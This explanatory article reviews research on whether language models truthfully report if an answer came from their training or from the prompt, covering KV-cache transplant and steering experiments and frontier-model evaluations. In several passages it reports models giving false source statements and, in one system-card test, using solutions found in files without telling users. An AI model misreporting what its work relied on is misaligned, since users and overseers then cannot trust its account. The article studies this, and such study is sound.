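# Accuracy of language models' self-reports about whether an answer came from training or context

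## What a source report is and how it can be checked

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training on a large amount of text sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. After training, new information usually reaches the model only through the prompt. A fact in a model's answer can therefore come from two places. *Parametric knowledge* is what a model can produce from its trained weights, without help from the prompt. *Contextual knowledge* is what it can produce only because the information is in its current prompt or conversation, typically because a user pasted in a document or a search tool fetched one. A model can also combine facts from one or both places to work out an answer that appears in neither.

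Whether an answer came from training or context matters to the reader. Someone who gives a model a lease and asks about the notice period needs the period in that lease, but a model trained on thousands of leases can easily give the usual period instead. The reader can ask the model where its answer came from. The reply is a *source report*, and it may be true or false.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, set up a very small version of this situation. They gave four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) a one-sentence document and then a question such as "What is the capital of France?" Their instructions told the models to use a relevant document even against their own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. Afterwards they asked for the source of the answer and offered two replies, "context" and "knowledge". The usual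 pattern looks like this:

| Document | What its one sentence states | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is France's capital | Paris | context |
| False | Tokyo is France's capital | Tokyo | context |
| Irrelevant | Ottawa is Canada's capital | Paris | knowledge |
| Neutral | Some snow was melting in the hills | Paris | knowledge |

The false sentence is a *counterfactual document*. Nothing in training would lead a model to name Tokyo, so that answer must have come from the document. The irrelevant and neutral sentences do not mention Paris, so if the model answers "Paris" after reading one of them, the answer must have come from the weights. With the true sentence, either the document or the weights alone would have produced "Paris". This is an *overdetermined answer*, and we can't tell its source from the answer itself.

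A source report is a claim about how the model produced its answer. People easily confuse it with a claim that the document supports the answer, which a reader can check by comparing only the two texts. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call a source corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it caused the model to make it. *ContextCite* (2024) points out that when a model misreads a passage, the passage causes the statement but does not support it. It is harder to catch a passage that supports a statement but did not cause it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a document that names Berlin as the capital of Germany. A model that got "Berlin" from the document writes the same sentence, with the same citation,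 as a model that already had the answer and attached a citation that agreed (post-rationalisation).

A source report can be true whether or not the answer is correct. A model that takes "Tokyo" from the document and reports "context" has given a wrong answer but a true report. If it ignores the document, recalls "Paris" and reports "context", the answer is correct but the report is false. Errors are nevertheless more common when a model uses the wrong source. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) found that error rates then rose by up to 70%, although using the right source did not guarantee a correct answer.

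### Three meanings of "came from the document"

Apart from questions of support and correctness, "the answer came from the document" can mean three things: the document contained the answer (containment), the answer would have changed had the document changed (dependence), or the computation that produced the answer used the document (use). All three hold for "Tokyo", but for "Paris" after a true document, some can hold while others don't.

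Containment is satisfied. Whether dependence is satisfied depends on what replaces the document. If the sentence about snow replaces it, the model still answers "Paris", so the report "context" is false. If the sentence about Tokyo replaces it, the model answers "Tokyo", so the same report about the same original answer is true. The snow sentence tests whether the model needed the document and the Tokyo sentence tests which source prevails when they conflict, and neither is obviously the right comparison.

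Philosophers of causation distinguish two versions of this problem, preemption and symmetrical overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates preemption with two assassins who take aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other sees this and holds back. The shooter caused the death even though the dictator would have died without her, so an effect does not have to depend on its cause. In symmetrical overdetermination, both processes run to completion, and David Lewis thought that people have no clear judgements about such cases. When a model could have got "Paris" from either the document or its training, the case could be of either kind. If reading the document stops the model from recalling the answer, the document is the cause. If both contribute, it may not be possible to credit just one.

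Deciding between these requires looking inside the model. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) gave two small models, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, factual questions with and without a short text containing the answer. They used causal tracing, which scrambles the input, restores the model's internal values one place at a time, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. For Llama 2, the layers that normally recall a fact about the question's subject had an average effect of 0.2 without the text and 0.0375 with it. These figures are not quite comparable, because in the runs with the text the researchers scrambled the text as well as the subject. A second test avoided this problem. With the text present, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the question's subject to the final position, which lowered the answer's probability by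 less than 5%. Blocking the flow from the answer word in the text lowered it by up to 20% in Llama 2 and 25% in Phi-2.

So for answers like these "context" is a true report on the use reading, even where the model would have given the same answer with no document at all. (It is likely rather than certain that it would have. The facts come from a list that an older model, GPT-2 XL, completes correctly.)

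*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), a more recent paper that compares entities named in text with entities shown in images, finds the same kind of suppression. Early attention to the context switches off much of the recall for the named entities. But attention to the context in late layers sometimes seemed to support the answer from memory, perhaps because the context adds to what the model retrieves about the entity. A model can therefore use the document and still give the answer it remembers. Use of the document is also a matter of degree, since *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) found that evidence in the prompt can influence the choice between answers without determining it.

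These distinctions affect what counts as an accurate report. Afendulev and colleagues treat "context" as the expected reply when the model is given the true document. That reply is correct about containment, probably correct about use, and incorrect about dependence if the alternative is the sentence about snow. They leave open whether the internal state behind the reply reflects the presence of evidence, its use, or both.

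### Answers that a model works out

Suppose a document says a conference will be held in "the capital of France" and a user asks for the city. The document doesn't mention Paris, and the model has no memory of the conference. The model has to combine the document's description with a fact from training, that Paris is the capital of France. A report that the answer came only from context, or only from training, would therefore be half true.

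Models can now often combine facts without writing down any steps. The post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested this with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Without written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 9.7% for the much older GPT-4.

How well a model combines facts depends heavily on whether they are in its memory or in the prompt. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of real facts ("In what year was the director of Jaws born?") and removed any chain with a direct link that would let a model skip a step. To test recall from memory, they kept only chains in which the model could state every fact. To test use of the prompt, they wrote out the facts under invented names and mixed in sixteen decoy chains. Three large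 open models combined two facts from the prompt every time, but two facts from memory only 37–64% of the time. With six facts, they succeeded 4–29% of the time from the prompt and 2–6% from memory, but 36–71% when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, which made both sources available. Much of that gain presumably comes from answers that draw on both, though real names also make guessing easier.

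Such answers are hard to label because recall can look like inference. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" only because her name and that country often occur together in training text. They therefore removed questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together. The distinction between recall and inference also depends on how familiar a phrase is. "The 17th US president" appears next to Andrew Johnson's name so often that a model hardly needs to infer whom it describes.

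A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it learned the fact or because the name sounds Swedish, as Saynova, Hagström and colleagues note in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024). They judged that, of the 1,209 facts Wadhwa and colleagues used, 510 probably allow this kind of shortcut and 365 are too obscure for the model to have memorised. Much of what researchers have labelled "recall" may therefore be shortcuts or guesses.

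There are two partial remedies. One is to edit the question. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) changes a mathematics problem slightly so that its meaning changes, and separately rewords it so that its meaning stays the same. A model that has memorised the answer tends to repeat it even when the meaning changes, while a model that works the answer out should give the same one after the rewording. The other remedy is to teach a model invented facts, which it cannot have seen combined. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. Invented facts therefore rule out recall, but they can make models look worse at inference than they are. An experiment can avoid most of the difficulty by testing only single facts, but it then leaves out inferred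 answers.

### Changing the prompt to find the source

To check a source report, experimenters must determine the answer's source without relying on the report. The main way to do this is *context manipulation*, which means adding, removing or altering text in the prompt to tell what the answer depended on.

The most precise version of the check replaces the true value in the document with a false one. If "Paris" is changed to "Tokyo", an answer of "Tokyo" indicates that the model used the document, and "Paris" indicates that it used memory. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) applies this method at scale to retrieval systems, mostly by changing dates. In 19–24% of cases, the answer contained neither value and so got no label. With Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of answers were labelled "memory" when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, compared with 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off.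 Presumably a model is less likely to repeat a value that looks absurd, and the method then records "memory" although the model may well have read and used the passage. Traces of the true value left in the document, for instance in a title, cause the same error.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran conflict tests on 31 models and found that the wording of the question alone could change a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points. A label obtained with one prompt may therefore not hold for another. A more basic limit is that inserting a false value shows only what the model does when its sources conflict. In the original run the sources agreed, so either could have produced the answer, and the test doesn't show which one did.

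The simpler method is to delete the document and ask again. If the answer disappears, the model needed the document, but if it stays the same, the test shows very little about which source the model used. Abbas and colleagues argue that removing a passage withdraws support from every candidate answer at once and never forces a choice between them. Their data also show that a model can know an answer and still follow the document. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 claims without any passages, but when the passages were edited to give a false value, it followed them for 191 of those claims.

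A third approach avoids the conflict by making only one source available. Brink and colleagues first use three prompt formats to test whether a model can name an entity without the passage. A model that fails all three might still know the entity, since a fourth phrasing might have worked, so they count the entity as known if any format succeeds. They then leave the name in the passage for unknown entities, so a correct answer has to come from the context, and remove it for known ones, so a correct answer has to come from memory.

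The drawback is that known and unknown facts also differ in other ways. Brink and colleagues trained classifiers on the text of the passages alone, with no access to the model, and they reached a macro-F1 of 0.65–0.67, compared with about 0.5 for guessing between two classes. A model could report its sources fairly well from the same cues, just by recognizing which subjects are famous, so researchers need to compare its reports with an outside-reader baseline (how well someone else could do from the transcript alone). This design also never produces an overdetermined answer.

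A related method uses fictitious documents, because memory cannot help with people and places that do not exist. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs such documents with factual ones. Models more often got the factual version right and the fictitious version wrong than the reverse. This suggests that memory helped somewhat across the whole set, but it does not identify the source of any one answer.

### Scoring the reports

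Once the true sources are known, a model's reports can be scored by the share that are correct, but this score is misleading when one source is rare. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the labelled claims came from memory, depending on the model. If 80 of 1,000 answers come from memory and the rest from the document, a model that always reports "document" is right 92% of the time. A model that correctly flags 60 of the 80 as memory, but wrongly flags 92 of the other 920, is right only 88.8% of the time, even though it identifies most of the answers that came from memory and the first model identifies none.

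| | Always "document" | Flags some as memory |
|---|---|---|
| Memory answers reported correctly | 0 of 80 (0%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Document answers reported correctly | 920 of 920 (100%) | 828 of 920 (90%) |
| Accuracy | 92% | 88.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 82.5% |
| "Memory" flags that are right | no flags | 60 of 152 (39%) |

Plain accuracy ranks the model whose reports carry no information above the better model. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of memory cases and the share of document cases that a model reports correctly, ranks the better model higher. But it doesn't show how often a "memory" report is wrong, which a user would care about. The better model's "memory" reports are wrong three times in five because memory answers are rare. If there were 500 cases of each kind and the model's accuracy on each kind stayed the same, it would report "memory" correctly 375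 times and wrongly 50 times, so 88% of its "memory" reports would be right.

Whether 39% correct flags is good enough depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing an answer that came from memory is *c* times as bad as a false flag, then by the rule that Abbas and colleagues give, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of correct flags is above 1/(1 + *c*). At 39%, a miss has to be about one and a half times as bad as a false flag.

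Some detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to pick a cut-off. *AUROC* summarizes performance over all cut-offs. It is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For a two-way report, with ties counted as half, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so it is 0.825 for the model that flags. Like balanced accuracy, it doesn't reflect how rare positive cases are.

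### The key-value cache and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. As a transformer processes each token, every layer computes two vectors from it, a key and a value, and stores them in the *key-value cache*. For each later token, the model uses the stored keys to set how much weight each earlier token gets, then takes in a weighted mix of the values. These vectors depend on the text that came before the token, so the words "What is the capital of France?" produce different vectors after a sentence about Paris than after a sentence about snow. When the user later asks for the source, the model can attend to the question's vectors as well as the document's, so it may have information about how it reached the answer that is not in the text.

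A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict some property, here the source of an answer. Often it is a weighted sum of the activations turned into a probability. Its training labels come from context manipulation, so the problems described above also apply to it. A successful probe also shows only that the activations contain information about the source, not that the model uses it.

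In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) found a direction in the activations that separates confidently worded claims from rumours. When learned on one set of geographical facts, it identified the confident claims in another set almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995–1). But changing the activations along this direction, one layer at a time, shifted the model's choice between context and memory by at most 0.038, while changing the wording shifted it by 0.45 to 0.49. However, exchanging activations across eight layers, along directions learned on the same task, reproduced 30–68% of the effect of wording.

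## Asking whether an answer came from the document or from memory

Afendulev and colleagues tested whether a model uses the information in its key-value cache when it reports where an answer came from. They had a model read a document and answer a question, then changed some of the cached vectors before asking for the answer's source. In their main experiments, the words of the conversation stayed the same, so any change in the report had to come from the cached vectors.

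They began with 155 candidate facts of eight kinds, including capitals, chemical symbols, authors and inventors. For each fact they wrote seven one-sentence documents: one true, two counterfactual, two irrelevant and two neutral. The false value always came from another fact of the same kind, so the false capital of France is a real capital. All seven documents for a fact had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could move vectors between runs without changing their position. They kept only the facts that a model could state when the prompt contained nothing but neutral text.

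The four models were OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, from Alibaba. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights. The researchers turned off the Qwen models' option to reason at length before answering. They counted whichever of the two permitted replies the model gave the higher probability as its source report. Replies that the model wrote freely agreed with this measure in 99.6–100% of cases.

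### Three ways to arrive at a report

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France, answers "Tokyo", and then reports that the answer came from context. It could have re-read the document and found "Tokyo" there. It could have known that Tokyo isn't the capital of France and inferred that the answer must have come from the document. Or it could have read a trace, meaning a record left in the cache while it was answering. Anyone with the transcript and some general knowledge could do the first two just as well, but they couldn't read the trace, because it isn't in the transcript.

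The usual reports alone show that judging can't be the whole explanation. "Paris" agrees with the model's knowledge whichever document it read, yet the model usually reports "context" after the sentence about Paris and "knowledge" after the sentence about snow. Re-reading is harder to rule out because it predicts all the usual reports. A model that checked only whether the document contains the answer would report "context" for the true and counterfactual documents and "knowledge" for the irrelevant and neutral ones.

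### Changing the document after the answer

If a model re-reads the document when it reports where its answer came from, changing the document after the answer should change the report. The researchers took runs in which the model had read that Tokyo is France's capital and had answered "Tokyo". They kept the vectors for the question and the answer, and either deleted the document's vectors or replaced them with those of a sentence about another country. No report changed in any of the four models. In the reverse test, a model had answered "Paris" from memory after reading an irrelevant document, and the researchers then replaced that document with the true sentence that Paris is France's capital. No report switched to "context".

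The model quoted the replacement correctly in every run that counted, so a failure to read the new document doesn't explain this result. Deletion is a slightly weaker test because Qwen3-32B, when asked to repeat the deleted sentence, rebuilt it from its own answer in 26.2% of cases.

The result also held for longer texts, which were Wikipedia paragraphs adapted from the question-answering benchmark DynamicQA. When the researchers deleted or replaced the false paragraph, 98.4–100% of "context" reports stayed the same. Inserting a true or false paragraph after an answer from memory never produced a "context" report.

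So the model doesn't decide where its answer came from by checking whichever document is in context when it is asked. But the original document could still have shaped the report earlier, because it was in context when the model processed the question and the answer.

### Moving the question and answer between runs

To find out whether the vectors for the question and answer carry the report, Afendulev and colleagues copied them from one run into another. One such transplant goes as follows:

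1. In the *recipient* run, the model reads the sentence about snow, gets the question "What is the capital of France?" and answers "Paris". If asked now, it would report "knowledge".
2. In the *donor* run, the model reads the true sentence about Paris, gets the same question and gives the same answer. It would report "context".
3. Because the two documents have the same number of tokens, each token of the question and answer has the same position in both runs. At every layer, the researchers overwrite the recipient's keys and values for those tokens with the donor's.
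4. They leave the vectors for the snow sentence alone and recompute nothing.
5. They ask the source question. As the model processes it, it can attend to the snow sentence from its own run and to the question and answer from the donor's.

The recipient now reports "context". Every eligible report followed the donor, in all four models, in both directions, and with both neutral and irrelevant documents. When the researchers put back the run's own vectors, or used a donor that had read the same kind of document, no report changed. With the Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2–100% of reports followed the donor. (As a close precedent they cite Jack Lindsey's 2025 experiment, in which planting a concept in Claude's activations made it likelier to accept words put in its mouth as intended.)

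The transcript of the altered run contains a sentence about snow, a question about France and the answer "Paris", so a reader would say that the answer came from memory. The model's source report is "context", which is wrong for this transcript. A source report can therefore depend on something that isn't in the transcript, although here that makes the report less accurate.

Most of the effect came from the vectors for the question. In three of the models, transplanting only the question's vectors changed 75–100% of reports, while transplanting only the answer's changed 0–3%. OLMo-3.1-32B was less consistent. When the researchers used a true-document donor to try to turn its "knowledge" reports into "context", transplanting the question's vectors alone changed 30% of reports, the answer's alone changed none, and both together changed all of them.

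Since the question comes before the answer, much of what determines the report must exist before the model has written any of the answer. The question's vectors could still contain both a judgement that the document is relevant and the model's choice of source, because the researchers counted everything between the document and the answer as part of the question. That includes the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the first word of its answer.

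They do seem to contain the judgement. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B the false document about Tokyo but transplanted the question from a run with an irrelevant document. When they asked the model to read the answer from the document, it replied in 77.4% of cases that the document didn't mention the subject. With a question from a neutral run, in 97.2% of cases the model reported "knowledge" but could still read "Tokyo" in the document.

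### Steering the report

A transplant replaces a great many numbers at once, and most of them presumably have nothing to do with the source. To isolate the part that matters, the researchers compared the value vectors of runs with a true document and runs with an irrelevant one. They worked layer by layer, and separately for the question and the answer. For each fact they averaged the vectors over the tokens and took the difference, then averaged the differences over facts:

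*d* = mean over facts of (average *V* with true document − average *V* with irrelevant document)

The result, *d*, is a direction that points from "irrelevant document" towards "true document". After the model had answered, they moved each value vector for the question and answer along it:

*V*′ = *V* ± α*d*

Adding *d* should push the report towards "context", and subtracting it should push it towards "knowledge". α sets the size of the push, which at α = 1 equals the average natural difference. The researchers did this only with the two smaller models. They fitted the directions on some kinds of fact, such as capitals and languages, and tested them on others, such as painters and inventors. The table shows the share of reports that changed.

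| Document | Change in report | Model | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | to "context" | OLMo-3-7B | 42.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Irrelevant | to "context" | Qwen3-8B | 4.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral | to "context" | OLMo-3-7B | 12.8% | 88.5% | 100% |
| Neutral | to "context" | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Counterfactual | to "knowledge" | OLMo-3-7B | 0% | 60.5% | 100% |
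| Counterfactual | to "knowledge" | Qwen3-8B | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |
| True | to "knowledge" | OLMo-3-7B | 0% | 46.6% | 98.9% |
| True | to "knowledge" | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 96.6% | 100% |

Random directions of the same size changed at most 1.1% of reports at these strengths. The steering also didn't simply confuse the models. With the counterfactual document at α = 3, both could still repeat the answer "Tokyo", quote the document and find "Tokyo" in it, but they reported that the answer came from their own knowledge.

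Steering at three times the natural size can have effects that the natural difference does not, and at α = 1 most reports did not change. Steering therefore shows that these directions can control the report, but not that they normally do. To test this, the researchers went back to transplants, which use vectors the model produced, and changed only the component along the fitted direction.

A made-up example with two numbers per vector shows how this works. Let the donor's vector be (5, 2) and the recipient's (1, 7), and let the fitted direction be the first number. A full transplant gives (5, 2). A *clamp* performs the transplant and then restores the recipient's first number, which gives (1, 2). The opposite edit copies only the donor's first number, which gives (5, 7). For any direction *u* of length 1, the clamped value vector is

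*v* = *v*<sub>D</sub> − (*v*<sub>D</sub> · *u*)*u* + (*v*<sub>R</sub> · *u*)*u*

where D stands for the donor and R for the recipient. The researchers fitted directions for the keys too, and edited them by rotation so that their length stayed the same. In earlier attempts without this precaution, even random directions had changed reports.

| Edit to the recipient's question and answer | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B |
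|---|---|---|
| Full transplant | 100% | 100% |
| Transplant with fitted components clamped | 1.1% | 0% |
| Transplant with other components of similar size clamped | 100% | 94.7% |
| Donor's fitted components only | 97.9% | 100% |

The fitted components make up about 12–16% of the squared difference between the runs' values and 25–36% of the squared difference between their keys, so a fairly small part of the difference produces nearly all of the effect. Clamping the values alone is not enough, since 50% of OLMo's reports and 34.2% of Qwen's still changed when the keys came from the donor. This experiment is stronger evidence than the steering because it needs no amplification. However, it covers only pairs of true and irrelevant documents, and the researchers didn't check whether the models could still repeat the answer or read the document after these joint edits.

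### Steering the answer itself

In the experiments so far, the answer was already fixed. Afendulev and colleagues next applied the same value directions, at α = 2, while the model was reading the question and writing its answer. They used the document about Tokyo, so the answer showed which source the model had followed. To make the test hard, they always steered against the instructions. They steered towards memory when the prompt told the model to follow the document, and towards the document when the prompt warned that it might contain errors.

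Steering towards memory changed the answer from the document's value to the remembered one in 71% of cases for OLMo-3-7B and 51% for Qwen3-8B. Steering towards the document worked in 85% of cases for OLMo and 73% for Qwen. Random directions had an effect in at most 4.1% of cases, except that they moved OLMo towards the document in 24%, so part of OLMo's 85% may come from disturbing the model in any way.

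The directions that control the report therefore also affect which source the model uses. The trace may be a record of the choice of source, or it may be a signal about what the document offers. Steering such a signal could also change the source, because the model will answer from memory if the document seems irrelevant and follow the document if it seems relevant.

### Whether the trace records evidence or its use

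The main experiment can't separate these possibilities, because the model is instructed to use the document's answer whenever there is one. A trace that recorded only "there is a relevant document here" would therefore lead to the same reports as a trace that recorded "I took the answer from the document".

The researchers tried to separate whether evidence is available from whether the model uses it by keeping the document the same and changing the instructions. With the sentence about Tokyo, a model told to put the document first should answer "Tokyo" and report "context", while a model warned that the document may be wrong should answer "Paris" and report "knowledge". To remove the effect of the instructions themselves, they measured how the same change of instructions altered the vectors when the document was irrelevant, and subtracted that.

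They kept an item only if the model gave both the right answer and the matching source report with both documents under both instructions. OLMo-3-7B met these conditions on 48.4% of items and Qwen3-8B on 77.9%. These figures depend on the answers as well as the reports, so they don't measure the accuracy of the reports alone. For example, an item fails if the model answers "Tokyo" despite the warning, even if it then truthfully reports "context" as its source.

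The items that passed show that the models don't always report "context" when the prompt contains a relevant document. But the models could have got these reports right in other ways, such as by inferring them from the instructions or from the mismatch between "Paris" and the document.

The direction fitted on this new comparison also steers reports when applied to the answer's values alone at α = 3. In Qwen3-8B, it changed 100% of counterfactual and 77.3% of true-document "context" reports to "knowledge", compared with 85.2% and 23.9% for the original direction applied in the same way. In OLMo-3-7B, it did no better than the original. Neither direction made Qwen report "context" after a neutral sentence when applied only to the answer.

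These results are consistent with a trace that at least partly reflects use, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The answers differ, so the direction may partly encode the words "Tokyo" and "Paris". The subtraction also assumes that the warning affects the model the same way whether or not the document is relevant. That seems doubtful, because the warning has little to act on when the document offers no answer. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.57 (1 would mean identical), so they partly overlap. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that neither direction reflects use alone.

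A better test would compare two runs that have the same document, instructions and answer but differ in whether the model used the document. That requires a separate measure of use, such as the blocking test by Wadhwa and colleagues. A probe could also read the trace without asking the model anything, as Brink and colleagues do, but its training labels would have to record whether the model used the document.

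### What the experiment implies about accuracy

The interventions explain what produces a report, while the evidence for how often ordinary reports are true comes from the rule for including runs. A run was included only if the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report. Depending on the model and the document, 92–100% of runs qualified, except for OLMo-3-7B with irrelevant documents, where 81–82% did and most of the failures were refusals to answer. Because every included run had the expected report, these percentages are minimums for how often the reports were as expected.

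This is a high rate in an easy setting. The documents were one sentence long, the facts were well known, the instructions told the model which source to prefer, and there were only two possible replies. The researchers used only one wording of the source question. The neutral sentences may not be entirely neutral, because Fouilhé and colleagues found that unrelated prose can act like coherent supporting context. A simple check of whether the document contains the answer also gives all the expected reports, so the high rate doesn't show that the trace makes the models more accurate than an outside reader. Afendulev and colleagues do not claim general accuracy.

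The rate also depends on whether "came from the document" means that the document contained the answer, that the model used the document, or that the model needed it. When the model answers "Paris" after the true document, the expected report is "context". That report is right in the first sense and probably in the second, but not in the third, because the screening showed that the model already knew the fact.

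Suppose all seven reports for a fact come out as expected, and we count "context" as correct only if the model needed the document. It needed the two counterfactual documents, and both of those reports are right. It didn't need the other five, and all of those reports are right except the one for the true document. Balanced accuracy is then (100% + 80%) / 2 = 90%. But the four correct reports in that group are easy, because the document doesn't mention the answer. In the other three cases, the model says "context" whether or not it needed the document, so balanced accuracy on those three is 50%. The reports therefore contain no information about need in the cases where a reader can't work out the source by comparing the answer with the document.

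Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, scored reports on a larger scale by whether the model needed the information to reach its answer. They gave models a question and a piece of information pointing to a particular answer, and told them to finish with a line naming anything supplied that the answer depended on, or "none". They then asked the same question four times without the information. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it had the information, but in at most one of the four repeats. They counted it as not influential if the model did not give the suggested answer when it had the information, or gave that answer in at least three of the repeats.

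One test used Qwen3-8B, this time with reasoning turned on, and passages from FaithEval, a benchmark that pairs science questions with text arguing for a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B credited the passage in 98% of the cases where it influenced the answer, but also in 65% of the cases where it did not. Because the passages argue for wrong answers, the model presumably kept to its own answer in most of this second group. Crediting the passage for such an answer is usually false, except in the sense that the passage was present. This looks much more like a report of what was available than of what the model used.

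Self-reports also varied with the kind of source. Zhou and colleagues used the same questions and suggested answers but presented the suggestions in different forms. Qwen3-8B never credited a user's suggestion that had changed its answer. It credited a web search result in 94% of cases where the result had changed its answer, and in 49% of cases where it had made no difference. A model that could reliably identify what its answer depended on shouldn't treat users' suggestions and search results so differently.

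### Reports by frontier models

Laboratories' most capable models might be expected to do better. Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models in October 2026 on 1,708 trivia and common-misconception questions. Each question came once with a correct and once with a wrong suggestion from a user who claimed to be unsure. The balanced accuracy of the source statements was between 0.50 and 0.66, where 0.50 is guessing. Six of the eleven show the range:

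| Model | Credited suggestions that changed the answer | Credited suggestions that made no difference | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

The first column of percentages is stronger evidence against the models' self-reports. When a suggestion changed the answer to the one suggested, the answer came from the suggestion on all three readings: the suggestion contained the answer, the answer depended on the suggestion, and the model must have used the suggestion somehow. A reply of "none" is therefore false on every reading. The second column is more ambiguous, because a model can make some use of a suggestion it didn't need.

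These failures concern a minority of replies, because suggestions seldom changed frontier models' answers. Each model had between 126 and 396 influential cases out of about 3,400 in total. The wording of the instruction probably does not explain the failures, because a stricter version, which told models to name only information that had changed their answer, barely helped the open models the researchers tested it on.

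In the tests of frontier models, the material most like a document was a note in the system prompt (the operator's instructions, which come before the user's message). The note gave a certain value as the answer to the user's question. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.42 to 0.84 across the eight models given the note. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, crediting the note in 98% of the cases where it influenced the answer and 29% of the cases where it didn't. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, those rates were 100% and 96%. Gemini scored 0.96 when the note was labelled as an answer key for grading, but only 0.53 with user suggestions. Some of these figures rest on few cases, but Gemini's rest on 40 or more influential cases in each setting. Its accuracy seems to depend more on how the prompt presents the information than on any general ability to tell what influenced it.

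Frontier models did not get retrieved documents in this study, so it doesn't settle how accurately they answer the document-or-memory question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a related test. Anthropic gave Claude programming tasks whose solution was already somewhere in the files, for example in a newer release of the same package, and checked whether the final message told the user about it. Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without saying so at a rate of 70.1%. The rate was higher for Claude Opus 5 and lower for Claude Mythos 5, although the difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 was not statistically significant. Nobody asked Claude where the solution came from, and a model that doesn't volunteer the source might still report it truthfully when asked.

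### Training models to report what they needed

Training can make models' reports more accurate. Zhou and colleagues took responses from four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, changed only the source statement to match what the repeated runs supported, and trained each model on the edited responses. Balanced accuracy for user suggestions rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. With the FaithEval passages, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77–0.84 across three training runs. It still credited 86–92% of the passages that had influenced its answers, but only 21–38% of those that had not.

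The results depended on whether the training targeted the reasoning or the final statement. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the final statement, which is what the user sees, stayed at 0.50. So a model's reasoning can include fairly accurate information about where its answer came from, even when its final statement leaves this out.

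Overdetermined answers remained the hardest. Among answers that agreed with the suggestion, the three main trained models scored 0.69–0.82. The researchers sampled 50 cases in which Qwen3-8B wrongly credited a suggestion or other piece of information, and in 48 of them the model would have given the same answer anyway. For example, it answered "32" in all four repeats when asked, without a suggestion, how many houses there are in a game of Monopoly. When a user suggested 32, it said it would not have given this answer without the suggestion. After training, the model also still failed to credit some suggestions that had changed its answer. Without a suggestion, it always named Bobby Ewing as Patrick Duffy's character in *Dallas*. When a user suggested J.R. Ewing, it gave that answer and wrote that it had relied on nothing.

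Even accurate reports need not come from an internal trace of the answer's source. A model could learn to estimate which questions it would get right unaided, which an outside reader can also do. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier given only the question and the suggested answer, and it predicted whether an adopted suggestion had been influential with an AUROC of 0.78. Adding the model's own source statement raised this to 0.87. But a classifier also told whether the suggestion was correct reached 0.91 without the statement, and adding the statement then raised this by only 0.03. The researchers therefore describe the trained reports as accurate but do not claim they are introspective.

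## Asking whether the user or the model supplied the words

*Reality monitoring* is distinguishing what one perceived from what one only imagined, such as whether one locked a door or merely thought about it. The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed in 1981 that people do this by judging the qualities of a memory, since perceived events tend to leave more sensory detail and imagined ones more traces of the mental work that produced them. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) note in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* that in tests with word pairs, people score well above chance but far from perfectly, and tend to remember words they imagined as words they saw.

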